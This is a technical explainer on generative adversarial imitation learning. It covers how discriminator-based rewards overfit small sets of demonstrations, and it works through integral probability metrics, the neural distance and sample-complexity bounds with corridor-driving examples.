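# Generalisation bounds for adversarial discriminators and the neural distance, and how they help to judge overfitting in learned imitation rewards

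## How does a discriminator become a reward, and what does it mean for that reward to overfit?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to score with a formula, as with driving or handling objects with a robot arm. The most direct method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Its weakness is that small errors lead the system into situations that no recording covers, where its predictions get worse, so the errors compound.

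Adversarial imitation learning instead trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the discriminator scores as the expert's. The learner practises by trial and error, so it also gets training in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. But what it learns depends on the discriminator's score, and the discriminator usually has only a handful of recordings of the expert to learn from. If it has merely memorised them, its score no longer measures how good the learner's behaviour is.

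### Two networks trained against each other

The idea comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of neural networks. The generator G turns random noise into artificial samples, for instance pictures of handwritten digits. The discriminator D takes a sample, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Training pushes D's output up on real data and down on generated data, and it changes G so that D's output on generated data rises. (The original comparison was with counterfeiters and police.) Formally, D maximises and G minimises

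E_real[ln D(x)] + E_generated[ln(1 − D(x))],

where E stands for the average over the real or the generated samples.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is the density of real data at a point x and q(x) is the density of generated data. It outputs 0.8 where real samples are four times as common as generated ones, and 0.5 everywhere once the generator matches the real data exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this exact match is the game's only solution when the generator and discriminator can be any functions. Actual networks have no such guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the game is nonconvex in the generator's weights and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence conditions fail.

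In practice, training alternates between a few steps on D and one step on G. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that training D to completion each time would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would cause D to overfit.

### From pictures to behaviour

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied this game to imitating behaviour. Most later work builds on their method, GAIL, which takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning to explain.

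A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, a starting distribution, a reward for each state-action pair, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action alone. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurred. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as a reward now. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1−γ), which Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, call the effective planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. The longer the horizon, the more small errors can accumulate.

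The counterpart of a GAN's distribution over images is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor (1−γ) makes the frequencies sum to one. Ho and Ermon leave it out, so their version sums to 1/(1−γ). Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure has reproduced the expert's policy. The expected discounted total of any reward equals 1/(1−γ) times that reward's average under ρ_π, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected discounted total under every reward function, including the true one, which was never specified.

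### One round of GAIL

Suppose an expert steers a small cart down a corridor two metres wide, and an engineer records three runs. The state consists of the cart's position along the corridor, its offset from the centre line and its speed. The expert stays within ten centimetres of the centre but takes a slightly different path each time.

A round of GAIL starts with the current policy driving the corridor several times while the program stores every state-action pair. The discriminator then takes some gradient steps on the expert's pairs, labelled 1, and the policy's pairs, labelled 0. Next, the program converts the discriminator's output on each of the policy's pairs into a reward, and a reinforcement learning step makes actions that lead to high total reward more likely. Ho and Ermon used an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one step, because their estimates of the right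 direction were noisy. The next round begins with new drives. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates the alternating updates with made-up scores: a policy update raises the learner's score from 0.3 to 0.7, and the discriminator's update lowers it to 0.5.

Here D is high for expert data. Ho and Ermon used the opposite convention, with D high for the learner and the policy minimising a cost of ln D. Replacing their D with 1 − D turns that cost into the reward −ln(1−D). According to Santana, most current software makes D high for expert data.

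Other rewards are possible, and they are easiest to compare through the discriminator's logit, ℓ = ln D − ln(1−D). For an ideal discriminator, ℓ equals ln(ρ_E/ρ_π), where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. The ratio ρ_E/ρ_π is how many times more often the expert visits a pair than the learner does. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) splits the method into two steps, estimating this ratio and turning it into a reward. AIRL and FAIRL in the table are later variants of GAIL.

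| Reward | From D | From ℓ | Value at D = 0.8 | Value at D = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL | −ln(1−D) | ln(1 + e^ℓ) | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| AIRL | ln D − ln(1−D) | ℓ | 1.39 | −4.60 |
| Log score | ln D | −ln(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | −0.22 | −4.61 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ·D/(1−D) | −ℓ·e^ℓ | −5.55 | 0.05 |

The first three rise with D, but FAIRL does not. It gives a small positive reward where the learner goes more often than the expert and a large negative reward where the expert goes more often. In a comparison of more than 500,000 trained agents, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found that FAIRL did much worse than the others, and they suspected that the exponential term was the cause.

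The sign of a reward can affect a policy's behaviour regardless of how well it imitates. Because GAIL's reward is always positive, a policy gains by prolonging the episode, however badly it drives. A cart trained on the log score, which is always negative, can avoid further penalties by hitting the wall and ending its run. On tasks where episodes vary in length, Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward performed far better until they removed this incentive by making ended episodes continue in a marked final state. Its lead then disappeared, which shows that some of the apparent imitation had come from the reward's sign.

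### Two discriminators for the same three runs

Suppose two discriminators both separate the three recorded runs from the swerving of an early policy. The first has learned "keeps to the centre" and outputs 0.8 whenever the cart is within ten centimetres of the centre line and 0.05 close to a wall. The second has memorised positions and outputs 0.99 within a millimetre of a recorded point and 0.01 everywhere else. The expert then drives a fourth run that is as good as the others but drifts four centimetres left where they drift right. GAIL's reward for each step is as follows.

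| Behaviour | "Keeps to the centre" | Memorised positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recorded run, repeated exactly | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| The new, equally good run | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| A run that scrapes the wall | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Over 100 steps, ignoring discounting, the first discriminator gives a total reward of about 161 for the new run and 5 for scraping the wall. The second gives 1 for either. A policy learns from differences in reward, so a low reward alone would do no harm. For an imitation reward, overfitting means losing the difference between good and bad behaviour, as the second discriminator has here. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) describes the same failure, in which the reward carries little information and neither network converges.

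The problem is that a discriminator that memorises the recordings classifies the data in hand better than one that does not. The empirical distribution puts equal weight on each recorded pair and none anywhere else. In a continuous space the policy almost never hits a recorded point exactly, so applying the formula for the best unrestricted discriminator to this distribution gives an output of 1 on the recordings and 0 everywhere else. Ho and Ermon described the same problem for the policy. Matching a finite sample exactly would forbid the policy every state-action pair that the expert did not visit during recording.

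So nothing in the training objective discourages memorising. Whatever restraint there is comes from the limits of the network and of its training. (The neural distance, the largest gap that a limited class of networks can find between two distributions, is the theorists' way of building that restraint into the measure itself.)

The two discriminators also behave differently later in training. Once the policy holds the centre line as the expert does, the centre-keeping discriminator can no longer distinguish policy from expert, and its output settles at 0.5. The memorising discriminator still separates them perfectly. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) traces GAIL's overfitting to this kind of trivial separation. High accuracy alone is not enough to diagnose overfitting, though, because a discriminator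 that has not overfitted is also accurate against a bad policy.

### One sample is fixed and the other is not

The discriminator compares a sample from the policy with one from the expert, and only the policy's sample can grow during training. Every round adds new driving from the policy, and Tucker and colleagues enlarged that sample further by keeping rollouts from several earlier rounds. The expert's sample is fixed and often tiny. Chirra and colleagues collected ten demonstrations per task and kept every twentieth step, which they describe as standard practice. In their 1,000-step simulated robot episodes, that leaves 500 state-action pairs.

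The discriminator trains on those same pairs in every round and keeps its weights between rounds. The GAN paper's precaution of taking only a few steps per round therefore slows memorisation but does not rule it out. More computation can reduce the sampling error on the learner's side, but reducing it on the expert's side requires more demonstrations.

### Three faults that look alike

People use "overfitting" loosely for three different faults, and the remedies differ.

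A discriminator that memorises, as in the corridor, relies on accidental features of the particular sample. Testing it on another run by the same expert shows this, and training it on enough additional runs fixes it.

A discriminator can also rely on an irrelevant cue that marks the demonstrations. Suppose the state includes a camera image, and the engineer recorded all the expert's runs with the cart's headlamp on but trains the policy with it off. The lamp then perfectly separates the expert's runs from the policy's. More demonstrations with the lamp on would not change this, and the policy cannot turn the lamp on. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built such a case by changing the colour of the gripper in demonstrations of a simulated robot lifting a block. Their GAIL baseline got worse at the task, even though they randomly distorted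 its images to prevent overfitting. They argue that general-purpose regularisation cannot prevent this, because the cue does differ between expert and learner. Where the cue is easier to learn than the task, strong regularisation may make the problem worse.

These two faults can overlap. In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues added two blocks irrelevant to the task, and the discriminator memorised their initial positions in all 100 demonstrations. Its scores on those demonstrations approached 1, while 25 demonstrations it had never trained on scored below 0.5. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) defines spurious features as those that do not generalise outside the training set. This fits the block positions but, read literally, excludes a lamp that appears in every expert run. It is more useful to ask whether a new expert run, recorded under the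 same conditions, would contain the cue.

Żołna and colleagues also trained learners on a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame of the learner's own, which is the reward a discriminator would give if it exploited a cue perfectly. The learners made no progress with the extra blocks present, but on plain lifting they reached roughly half the reward achieved by their own method. This progress presumably came from the demonstrations, which were also in the learner's replay memory (the store of past experience it trains on). Some improvement in the policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

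The remaining fault can arise even when the discriminator scores the expert correctly. Suppose we stop training the centre-keeping discriminator but continue optimising the policy. The discriminator's score depends on offset but not speed, because no early policy stood still. A cart that parks on the centre line therefore collects 1.61 per step until the episode ends. New expert runs still score 0.8, so checking against them doesn't reveal the fault, and more demonstrations of the same kind may not help much either.

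In the full loop, the parked cart would be labelled 0 in the next round, and the discriminator, which takes speed as an input, could learn to give it a lower score. Ho and Ermon accordingly describe the discriminator as a local cost function that gives the policy a direction from where it currently is. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly warn that a GAN generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator collapses many noise inputs into the same output. Blondé and colleagues, whose learner reuses old experience, recompute each stored reward with the latest discriminator throughout training.

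The cure for a stale reward is thus to keep updating the discriminator, and every update is another pass over the same few demonstrations.

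## What is the neural distance, and why not use the usual distances between distributions?

A discriminator's score is computed from samples, but the engineer wants to know how far the policy's overall behaviour is from the expert's. How well samples can estimate that distance depends on how it is measured, and estimates of two of the best-known distances between distributions can be badly wrong.

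### The largest gap that a class of functions shows

Let μ be the expert's distribution and ν the learner's. Any function f that assigns a number to each state-action pair has an average under μ and an average under ν. Suppose f is 1 within ten centimetres of the corridor's centre line and 0 elsewhere. If the expert spends 98% of its time there and the learner 60%, then f shows a gap of 0.38. An integral probability metric is the largest gap that any function in a chosen class F shows:

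d_F(μ,ν) = sup over f in F of (E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]).

Here "sup", the supremum, is the maximum gap, or the limit that the gaps approach if no single function attains it. Müller (1997) named these distances and gave a unified theory of them in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*. The function f acts as the discriminator, since the best f is high where the expert goes and low where the learner goes. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) showed in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that, for a suitable loss, d_F is exactly the negative of the lowest average loss that a classifier restricted to F can reach.

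Several familiar distances differ only in F. Total variation allows every function with values between −1 and 1. (Many authors halve it, which gives the largest difference in probability that μ and ν assign to any event.) The Wasserstein-1 distance allows every 1-Lipschitz function, meaning one whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. It also equals the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting work as mass times distance moved, and hence has the name earth mover's distance. The maximum mean discrepancy allows weighted sums of smooth bumps, with a limit on their overall size. (Formally, F is the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)

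For the neural distance, F is a set of neural networks with a fixed architecture and limited weights. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as the "neural net distance".

### Five distances between the same two distributions

Put a box in the middle of the corridor. The expert steers round it, passing 40 centimetres to the left half the time and 40 centimetres to the right the other half. The learner passes left a quarter of the time and right a quarter of the time, and otherwise drives into the box. Write x for the offset as the cart reaches the box, in units of 40 centimetres, so that x is −1, 0 or 1. The gap that a function f shows is then

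E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] = ¼f(−1) − ½f(0) + ¼f(1).

The first example is a very limited class, the straight lines f(x) = wx + b with w between −1 and 1, which are networks with no hidden layer. The average value of such a function depends only on the average offset, which is zero for both drivers. The terms therefore cancel for every w and b, and the distance is 0.

If we allow all 1-Lipschitz functions, the gap equals ¼[f(−1) − f(0)] + ¼[f(1) − f(0)]. Neither bracket can exceed 1, so the distance is at most ½, and the function f(x) = |x| reaches this bound. The earth mover's calculation gives the same value because half of the learner's mass sits at the box and has to move one unit.

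| Functions allowed | Distance | A function that attains it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values between −1 and 1 | Total variation | 1 beside the box, −1 at the box | 1 |
| Slope at most 1 | Wasserstein-1 | \|x\| | 0.5 |
| Sums of Gaussian bumps of width 1, norm at most 1 | Maximum mean discrepancy | A smooth dip at the box | 0.30 |
| One neuron, ±max(0, wx + b), with w between −1 and 1 | Neural | max(0, x) | 0.25 |
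| Straight lines with w between −1 and 1 | Neural, no hidden layer | Any | 0 |

The single neuron in the table is a ReLU, which outputs its weighted input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output can rise towards one side of the box but not both. The sum of two such neurons can equal |x|, which gives the full Wasserstein distance of 0.5.

The last row shows why an integral probability metric may not be a true metric. A true metric is zero only between identical distributions, but when F contains only straight lines, the distance is zero between an expert who never hits the box and a learner who hits it half the time. Müller calls such a measure a semimetric, and it is also commonly called a pseudometric. It becomes a metric exactly when, for any two different distributions, F contains a function whose average differs between them. Adding functions to F can raise the distance but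 never lower it.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, proved that single ReLU neurons with bounded weights are enough to meet that condition when the data lie in a closed, bounded region. If every neuron has the same average under μ and ν, then so does every weighted sum of neurons, and such sums can approximate any continuous function. For networks of this kind, the distance between different distributions is not exactly zero, but in practice it can be tiny even when they are very different. It can still be exactly zero if the input leaves out something that distinguishes the distributions. For instance, no network could detect the parked cart without speed or position in its input.

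### Even classes and bounded classes

Theorems about these distances usually require F to be even, meaning that whenever F contains f it also contains −f. Without this, the formula can give a negative value. If F contained only −|x|, the "distance" in the example would be −½. Müller avoided the problem by taking the absolute value of each gap, which gives the same distance when F is even. Arora and colleagues work with discriminators whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, where −D is not available, so they require the class to contain 1 − D whenever it contains D. This also reverses the sign of the gap, because the constant 1 has the same average under both distributions.

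F also needs a limit on how far its functions can be scaled up. If it contained |x|, 10|x|, 100|x| and so on, the gaps would grow without end. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that with no restriction on F, the distance is 0 between identical distributions and infinite between any others. Total variation limits a function's values, Wasserstein-1 limits its slope, and the neural distance usually limits the network's weights. For the usual networks on bounded inputs, limiting the weights also limits the slope, so the neural distance can't exceed a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein-1 distance.

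The limit on the discriminator also sets the scale of the distance. Doubling the permitted slope doubles the Wasserstein value in the table. A neural distance of 0.2 therefore means very little unless we also know the architecture and the bounds on its weights.

### The logarithm in GANs and GAIL

GANs and GAIL often use logarithms rather than a plain difference of averages. Arora and colleagues cover both cases with one formula, the F-divergence:

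d_{F,φ}(μ,ν) = sup over D in F of (E_μ[φ(D(x))] + E_ν[φ(1 − D(x))]) − 2φ(½).

The measuring function φ converts the discriminator's output into a score. It has to be concave, so that when μ and ν are identical no discriminator scores higher than one that always outputs ½. Subtracting 2φ(½), the total score of that constant discriminator, makes the divergence between identical distributions zero, provided that F contains the constant discriminator.

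With φ(t) = t, the formula reduces to E_μ[D] − E_ν[D], an integral probability metric. With φ(t) = ln t it is the GAN objective plus 2 ln 2. If F then contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the best discriminator is again p/(p+q), with p and q now the densities of μ and ν, and the result is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(μ,ν) = ½E_μ[ln(2p/(p+q))] + ½E_ν[ln(2q/(p+q))].

This runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that never overlap. (Arora and colleagues omit the factor of two, which makes no difference to which generator is best.)

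In the box example, the two choices of φ produce different discriminators. The linear objective pushes D to 1 beside the box and 0 at it, for a gap of ½. It would still push D to 1 beside the box if the expert passed there only slightly more often than the learner. The logarithmic objective gives D = 2/3 on each side of the box, because the expert passes there twice as often as the learner, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.22. So only the logarithmic objective makes D reflect the ratio of frequencies that GAIL's reward formulas assume.

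However, ln t has no lower limit, so one expert sample that D scores at 0.0001 contributes −9.2 to the sum and can outweigh many ordinary samples. According to Arora and colleagues, practitioners often use ln(δ + (1−δ)t) instead, for some small δ. With δ = 0.01, no sample can contribute less than about −4.6. The theorems in their paper need a lower limit of this kind.

The theory therefore still covers GAIL, but the logarithm in GAIL's objective means that it is not an integral probability metric. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that belongs to both the integral probability metrics and the family built from density ratios, which includes the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

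### Why the usual distances fail on samples

Even with perfect knowledge of both distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence can be a poor guide for training. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, give an example in which real points lie uniformly along one line segment and generated points along a parallel one at a distance θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2 for every θ other than 0. A cart that always drove one centimetre to the side of the expert's line would therefore score as badly as one that drove a metre away, and moving slightly closer would not lower the divergence. The Wasserstein distance, which they proposed as the remedy, is |θ|, so it falls steadily as the segments approach each other.

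With finite samples, though, both distances fail. Lemma 1 of Arora and colleagues takes μ to be the Gaussian N(0, I/d), in which each of d coordinates is independent with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Let μ_m be the empirical distribution of m samples from μ. For large d, and any m that grows only as a polynomial in d,

JS(μ, μ_m) = ln 2 and W(μ, μ_m) ≥ 1.1,

the second with high probability. Since μ_m is a fair sample of μ, one would hope for values near 0.

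The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the Gaussian and μ_m is at its maximum for every finite m and in every dimension. The Gaussian gives zero probability to any finite set of points, while μ_m puts all its probability on the m samples. A discriminator that memorises the samples, outputting 1 on them and 0 elsewhere, therefore separates the two distributions perfectly.

The Wasserstein result holds because independent samples in high dimensions are almost always far apart. The squared length of a sample is a sum of d small terms that average 1/d each, so it is almost always close to 1. Two independent samples are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between them is close to 1 + 1 = 2, and the distance is close to √2, or 1.41. With d = 1,000, a standard tail bound shows that a fresh point has less than a one in 30 billion chance of landing within 1.2 of a given sample. With a million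 samples, its chance of landing within 1.2 of any of them is still below one in 30,000. Turning μ into μ_m therefore means moving nearly all the mass at least 1.2, so the Wasserstein distance is above 1.1. Adding samples helps only when their number becomes exponential in d.

(The written proof fixes the samples "arbitrarily", which is too generous. A sample at the origin would be only about 1 away from most fresh points. The argument does hold for samples that actually come from the Gaussian, whose lengths are nearly always close to 1.)

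Arora and colleagues conclude that the distance measured between samples can be too large or too small. If the generator has learned the Gaussian exactly, the true distance is 0, but a sample from the generator and a sample from the data are still at least 1.1 apart. If the generator instead merely reproduces the m training points, enough draws from it will match the training data almost perfectly, so the measured distance is about 0 even though the true distance is at least 1.1.

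We can use the same geometry for a third comparison, with a generator that always outputs the zero vector. Every data sample has length about 1, so this generator is about 1 away from the data.

| Generator | Wasserstein distance on samples | True Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduces the training points | About 0 | At least 1.1 |
| Always outputs zero | About 1 | About 1 |
| Matches the Gaussian exactly | At least 1.1 | 0 |

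Ranking the three generators by their samples gives exactly the wrong order. In imitation learning, the top row corresponds to a policy that replays the recorded runs and the bottom row to one that has learned the expert's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues show that blurring the samples, so that each point becomes a small cloud and the two sets can overlap, does not fix the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unless the noise, relative to the spread of the data, exceeds a constant divided by √(ln m), the clouds barely overlap and the divergence stays above ln 2 − 1/m.

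The lemma concerns large d, so it has little bearing on a cart described by three numbers. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) treat 1,000 points as enough for an accurate Wasserstein distance in two dimensions. In general the expected error shrinks only as n^(−1/d) with n samples, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. They measured the distance between pairs of samples from one 20-dimensional Gaussian, using up to 10,000 points, and extrapolated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 points. The error depends on the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, which they cite as about 20 for two standard image collections. Data from an expert who repeats a smooth movement may vary in fewer, and then the Wasserstein distance is easier to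 estimate than the number of sensors suggests.

Limiting the class of functions can shrink the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a distance on samples and the same distance on the full distributions. With linear functions whose weight vector has length at most 1, the distance between two distributions is the distance between their means. Between the Gaussian and 10,000 samples from it, that is about 0.01 in any dimension, so the gap almost vanishes. Linear functions are too crude to be useful, since they also give a distance of about 0 for the generator that always outputs zero. But Arora and colleagues proved that real networks keep much of the advantage, with the number of samples needed depending mainly on the number of parameters.

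### What a "Wasserstein" GAN minimises

Arora and colleagues point out that their lemma does not contradict the good results of Wasserstein GANs, because those systems never compute the Wasserstein distance. No program can search all 1-Lipschitz functions, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead trained a network and clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. They called this "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but kept it because it was simple and worked. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes the clipped networks as a subset of the k-Lipschitz functions, for a k that depends on the clipping value and the architecture. The supremum over that subset is by definition a neural distance, as Zhang and colleagues state. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) still presents the method as a network approximation to the Lipschitz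 class.

Stanczuk and colleagues found that the approximation can be poor. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 images, small enough to calculate the Wasserstein distance exactly, and got 41.21. They then trained a discriminator on these sets with the gradient penalty, a later substitute for clipping that pushes the slope towards 1. After 300,000 updates, the discriminator's estimate was still about ten times too small, even when corrected for its actual slope. A shortage of data cannot explain this error, because both sets were fully available. In real training, the discriminator typically gets ten updates or fewer before the generator changes.

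They also tried the c-transform, a more accurate method that *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (2019) had compared with clipping and the gradient penalty. It closely estimated the Wasserstein distance between training batches, but the faces it generated were blurry, while those from the gradient penalty looked realistic. Part of the reason is the effect in the table above. Stanczuk and colleagues found that averaged images, taken from the centres of clusters in the data, had a lower Wasserstein distance to batches of real images than other real images did. They also blame the distance itself, which compares images pixel by pixel, so the experiment does not establish that sampling error alone caused the blur.

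Arjovsky and colleagues had reported that the discriminator's loss fell as the generated images improved. In their face experiment with the gradient penalty, Stanczuk and colleagues saw the images improve without the loss falling. They explain that the loss measures how the generator is doing against its current discriminator.

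## How many samples are needed before a discriminator's training score can be trusted?

Suppose an engineer fixes a discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1 before recording anything, then averages its output over independent samples of expert behaviour. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average, 185 samples are enough to put this average within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability. But training chooses the discriminator after the recording and favours one that scores those particular samples highly, so the average can be far off, as it was for the discriminator that memorised positions in the corridor. A guarantee for a trained discriminator therefore has to cover every discriminator that training could have chosen, and the number of samples needed depends on how varied those discriminators are.

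### A bound that counts parameters

Theorem 3.1 of Arora and colleagues gives such a guarantee for the F-divergence, the formula that covers both the neural distance and the logarithmic GAN objective. The discriminators have p parameters. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The measuring function φ takes values between −Δ and Δ.
- Changing the input of φ by t changes its value by at most L_φ·t.
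- Moving the parameters a distance t changes the discriminator's output on any input by at most L·t. (This L concerns changes to the weights, not the slope with respect to the input that defines the Wasserstein distance.)

Take m samples from each distribution, with

m ≥ c·p·Δ²·log(L·L_φ·p/ε)/ε²

for a universal constant c. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), the divergence on the samples is within ε of the divergence on the full distributions.

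For the proof, it is enough to show that, for every discriminator at once, the average of φ(D) over the expert's samples is within ε/2 of its true average, and that the same holds for φ(1 − D) over the learner's samples. Each discriminator's total score then differs by at most ε between the samples and the full distributions, so the highest score also differs by at most ε.

There are infinitely many discriminators to check, so the next step is to pick a finite grid of parameter settings such that every setting lies within ε/(8·L·L_φ) of a grid point. If the parameters lie in a ball of radius 1, a grid of (24·L·L_φ/ε)^p points is enough. This number is enormous, but its logarithm is only p·log(24·L·L_φ/ε).

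At a single grid point, Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did to the discriminator fixed in advance, so the chance that the sample average is off by more than ε/4 is at most 2·exp(−ε²m/(32Δ²)). (The published proof has 2 in place of 32, but the constant c absorbs the difference.) By the union bound, the chance of such an error anywhere on the grid is at most the sum of the chances at each point, so the exponential is multiplied by the size of the grid. The product is small once ε²m/(32Δ²) is comfortably larger than the logarithm of the grid's size, and this condition gives the formula for m.

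The bound must also hold for discriminators between grid points. Moving from any discriminator to its nearest grid point changes φ(D) by at most L·L_φ·ε/(8·L·L_φ) = ε/8 on every input, so the sample average and the true average each change by at most ε/8. The error at the grid point is at most ε/4, so the total error is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2, as required.

With this many samples, no discriminator in the class can score the recordings near 1 and the rest of the expert's behaviour near 0. Memorising is therefore impossible, however training searches the class.

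The required number of samples is large, however. For 100,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 10 million. With φ(t) = t and L = 1,000, the constants and the logarithm in the steps above multiply this by about 100, giving about a billion samples. (Here Δ is ½, because subtracting a constant from φ makes no difference.) L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but raising it from 1,000 to 1 million only increases the number of samples from about 1 billion to 1.5 billion.

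GAIL's logarithm, in the bounded form ln(0.01 + 0.99t), requires about 30 times as many samples as φ(t) = t. It varies by 4.6, compared with 1 for φ(t) = t, and the sample size grows with the square of that range. The logarithm's steep slope near zero increases the number further.

### Why the same demonstrations can serve every round

Corollary 3.1 of Arora and colleagues shows that training can reuse the same demonstrations in every round without weakening the evidence, even though reusing data after adapting to earlier results usually weakens it in statistics. If training passes through K generators, with log K ≤ p, a sample size of the same form keeps the measured divergence within ε of the true one in all K rounds at once.

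This holds because the proof treats the two samples separately. The part about the expert's sample covers every discriminator in the class and does not involve the learner, so an expert sample that is representative for all of those discriminators in round 1 is still representative in round 10,000, however much the policy has changed. The learner's sample must be redrawn in each round, after that round's policy is fixed. The chances of an unlucky draw add up over the rounds, but the condition log K ≤ p keeps their sum small. With p = 100,000 parameters, K could be as large as e^100,000 rounds.

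Having too few demonstrations for the discriminator class causes overfitting, not repeated passes over them in themselves. With fewer than the required m demonstrations, the corollary gives no guarantee. Repetition can then do harm, because it gives the discriminator time to find functions that fit the recordings by accident.

Two other assumptions often fail in imitation learning. The first is that the expert is compared with fresh samples from the current policy, which is not the case when a learner reuses old experience, as that of Blondé and colleagues does. The second is that the samples are independent. Consecutive steps of one run are nearly identical, so a thousand steps from one demonstration can contain far less information than a thousand independent state-action pairs.

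### A guarantee for the learner that training produces

Arora and colleagues bound the error in a measured distance. Zhang and colleagues bound how far the trained learner ends up from the expert. Let μ̂_m be the empirical distribution of the m expert samples, and let G be the set of distributions that the learner can produce. Suppose training finds a ν_m in G whose neural distance from μ̂_m is within ε of the smallest possible. (This ε measures imperfect optimisation.) The triangle inequality then gives

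d_F(μ,ν_m) ≤ d_F(μ,μ̂_m) + d_F(μ̂_m,ν_m)

≤ d_F(μ,μ̂_m) + inf over ν in G of d_F(μ̂_m,ν) + ε

≤ 2·d_F(μ,μ̂_m) + inf over ν in G of d_F(μ,ν) + ε.

The second line holds because ν_m is nearly the best fit to the sample. The third follows from using the triangle inequality again to replace the sample with the true distribution. The learner's excess distance (how much farther it is from the expert than the best learner in G) is therefore at most 2·d_F(μ,μ̂_m) + ε.

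This excess does not depend on the size of G, so a policy network with ten million weights has the same guarantee as one with a hundred, provided that training optimises both equally well. Larger models are usually expected to need more data, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the discriminators also define the distance used in the theorem to evaluate the learner. If a large policy overfits in a way that no discriminator in F can detect, that distance does not increase.

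The remaining step is to bound d_F(μ,μ̂_m), the largest error that the sample causes for any discriminator. If the discriminators' outputs lie between −Δ and Δ, replacing one of the m samples changes this quantity by at most 2Δ/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions whose change is limited in this way, then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, d_F(μ,μ̂_m) exceeds its expected value by at most Δ√(2·log(1/δ)/m).

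To bound the expected value, imagine a second sample of m expert pairs, and use its average in place of the unknown true average. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th pair of one with the i-th pair of the other changes nothing on average. Deciding each swap by a coin toss attaches a random sign τ_i, +1 or −1, to each difference. Splitting the differences into two equal halves gives the Rademacher complexity:

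R_m(F) = E[sup over f in F of (2/m)·Σ τ_i·f(X_i)].

The complexity measures how well the class can match random labels. A class that contains every function with values between −1 and 1 can match any labels perfectly, so its complexity is 2 however large the sample size m is. Linear functions match random labels much less closely. If the weight vector and the inputs X_i have length at most 1, the best fit to the random labels τ_i is (2/m) times the length of Σ τ_i·X_i. Because the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and that length is at most √m on average. The complexity is therefore at most 2/√m, which is 0.02 for 10,000 samples.

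Putting the pieces together gives Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues. For an even class F, with probability at least 1 − δ,

d_F(μ,ν_m) − inf over ν in G of d_F(μ,ν) ≤ 2R_m(F) + 2Δ√(2·log(1/δ)/m) + ε.

The definition of R_m varies between papers, so it needs checking before a value is reused. Zhang and colleagues multiply the sum by 2/m. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiply it by 1/m and put the factor of 2 in their theorem instead. Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, also use 1/m, but take the absolute value of the sum. Using a value from either of the last two papers in the formula above without doubling it would halve the main term.

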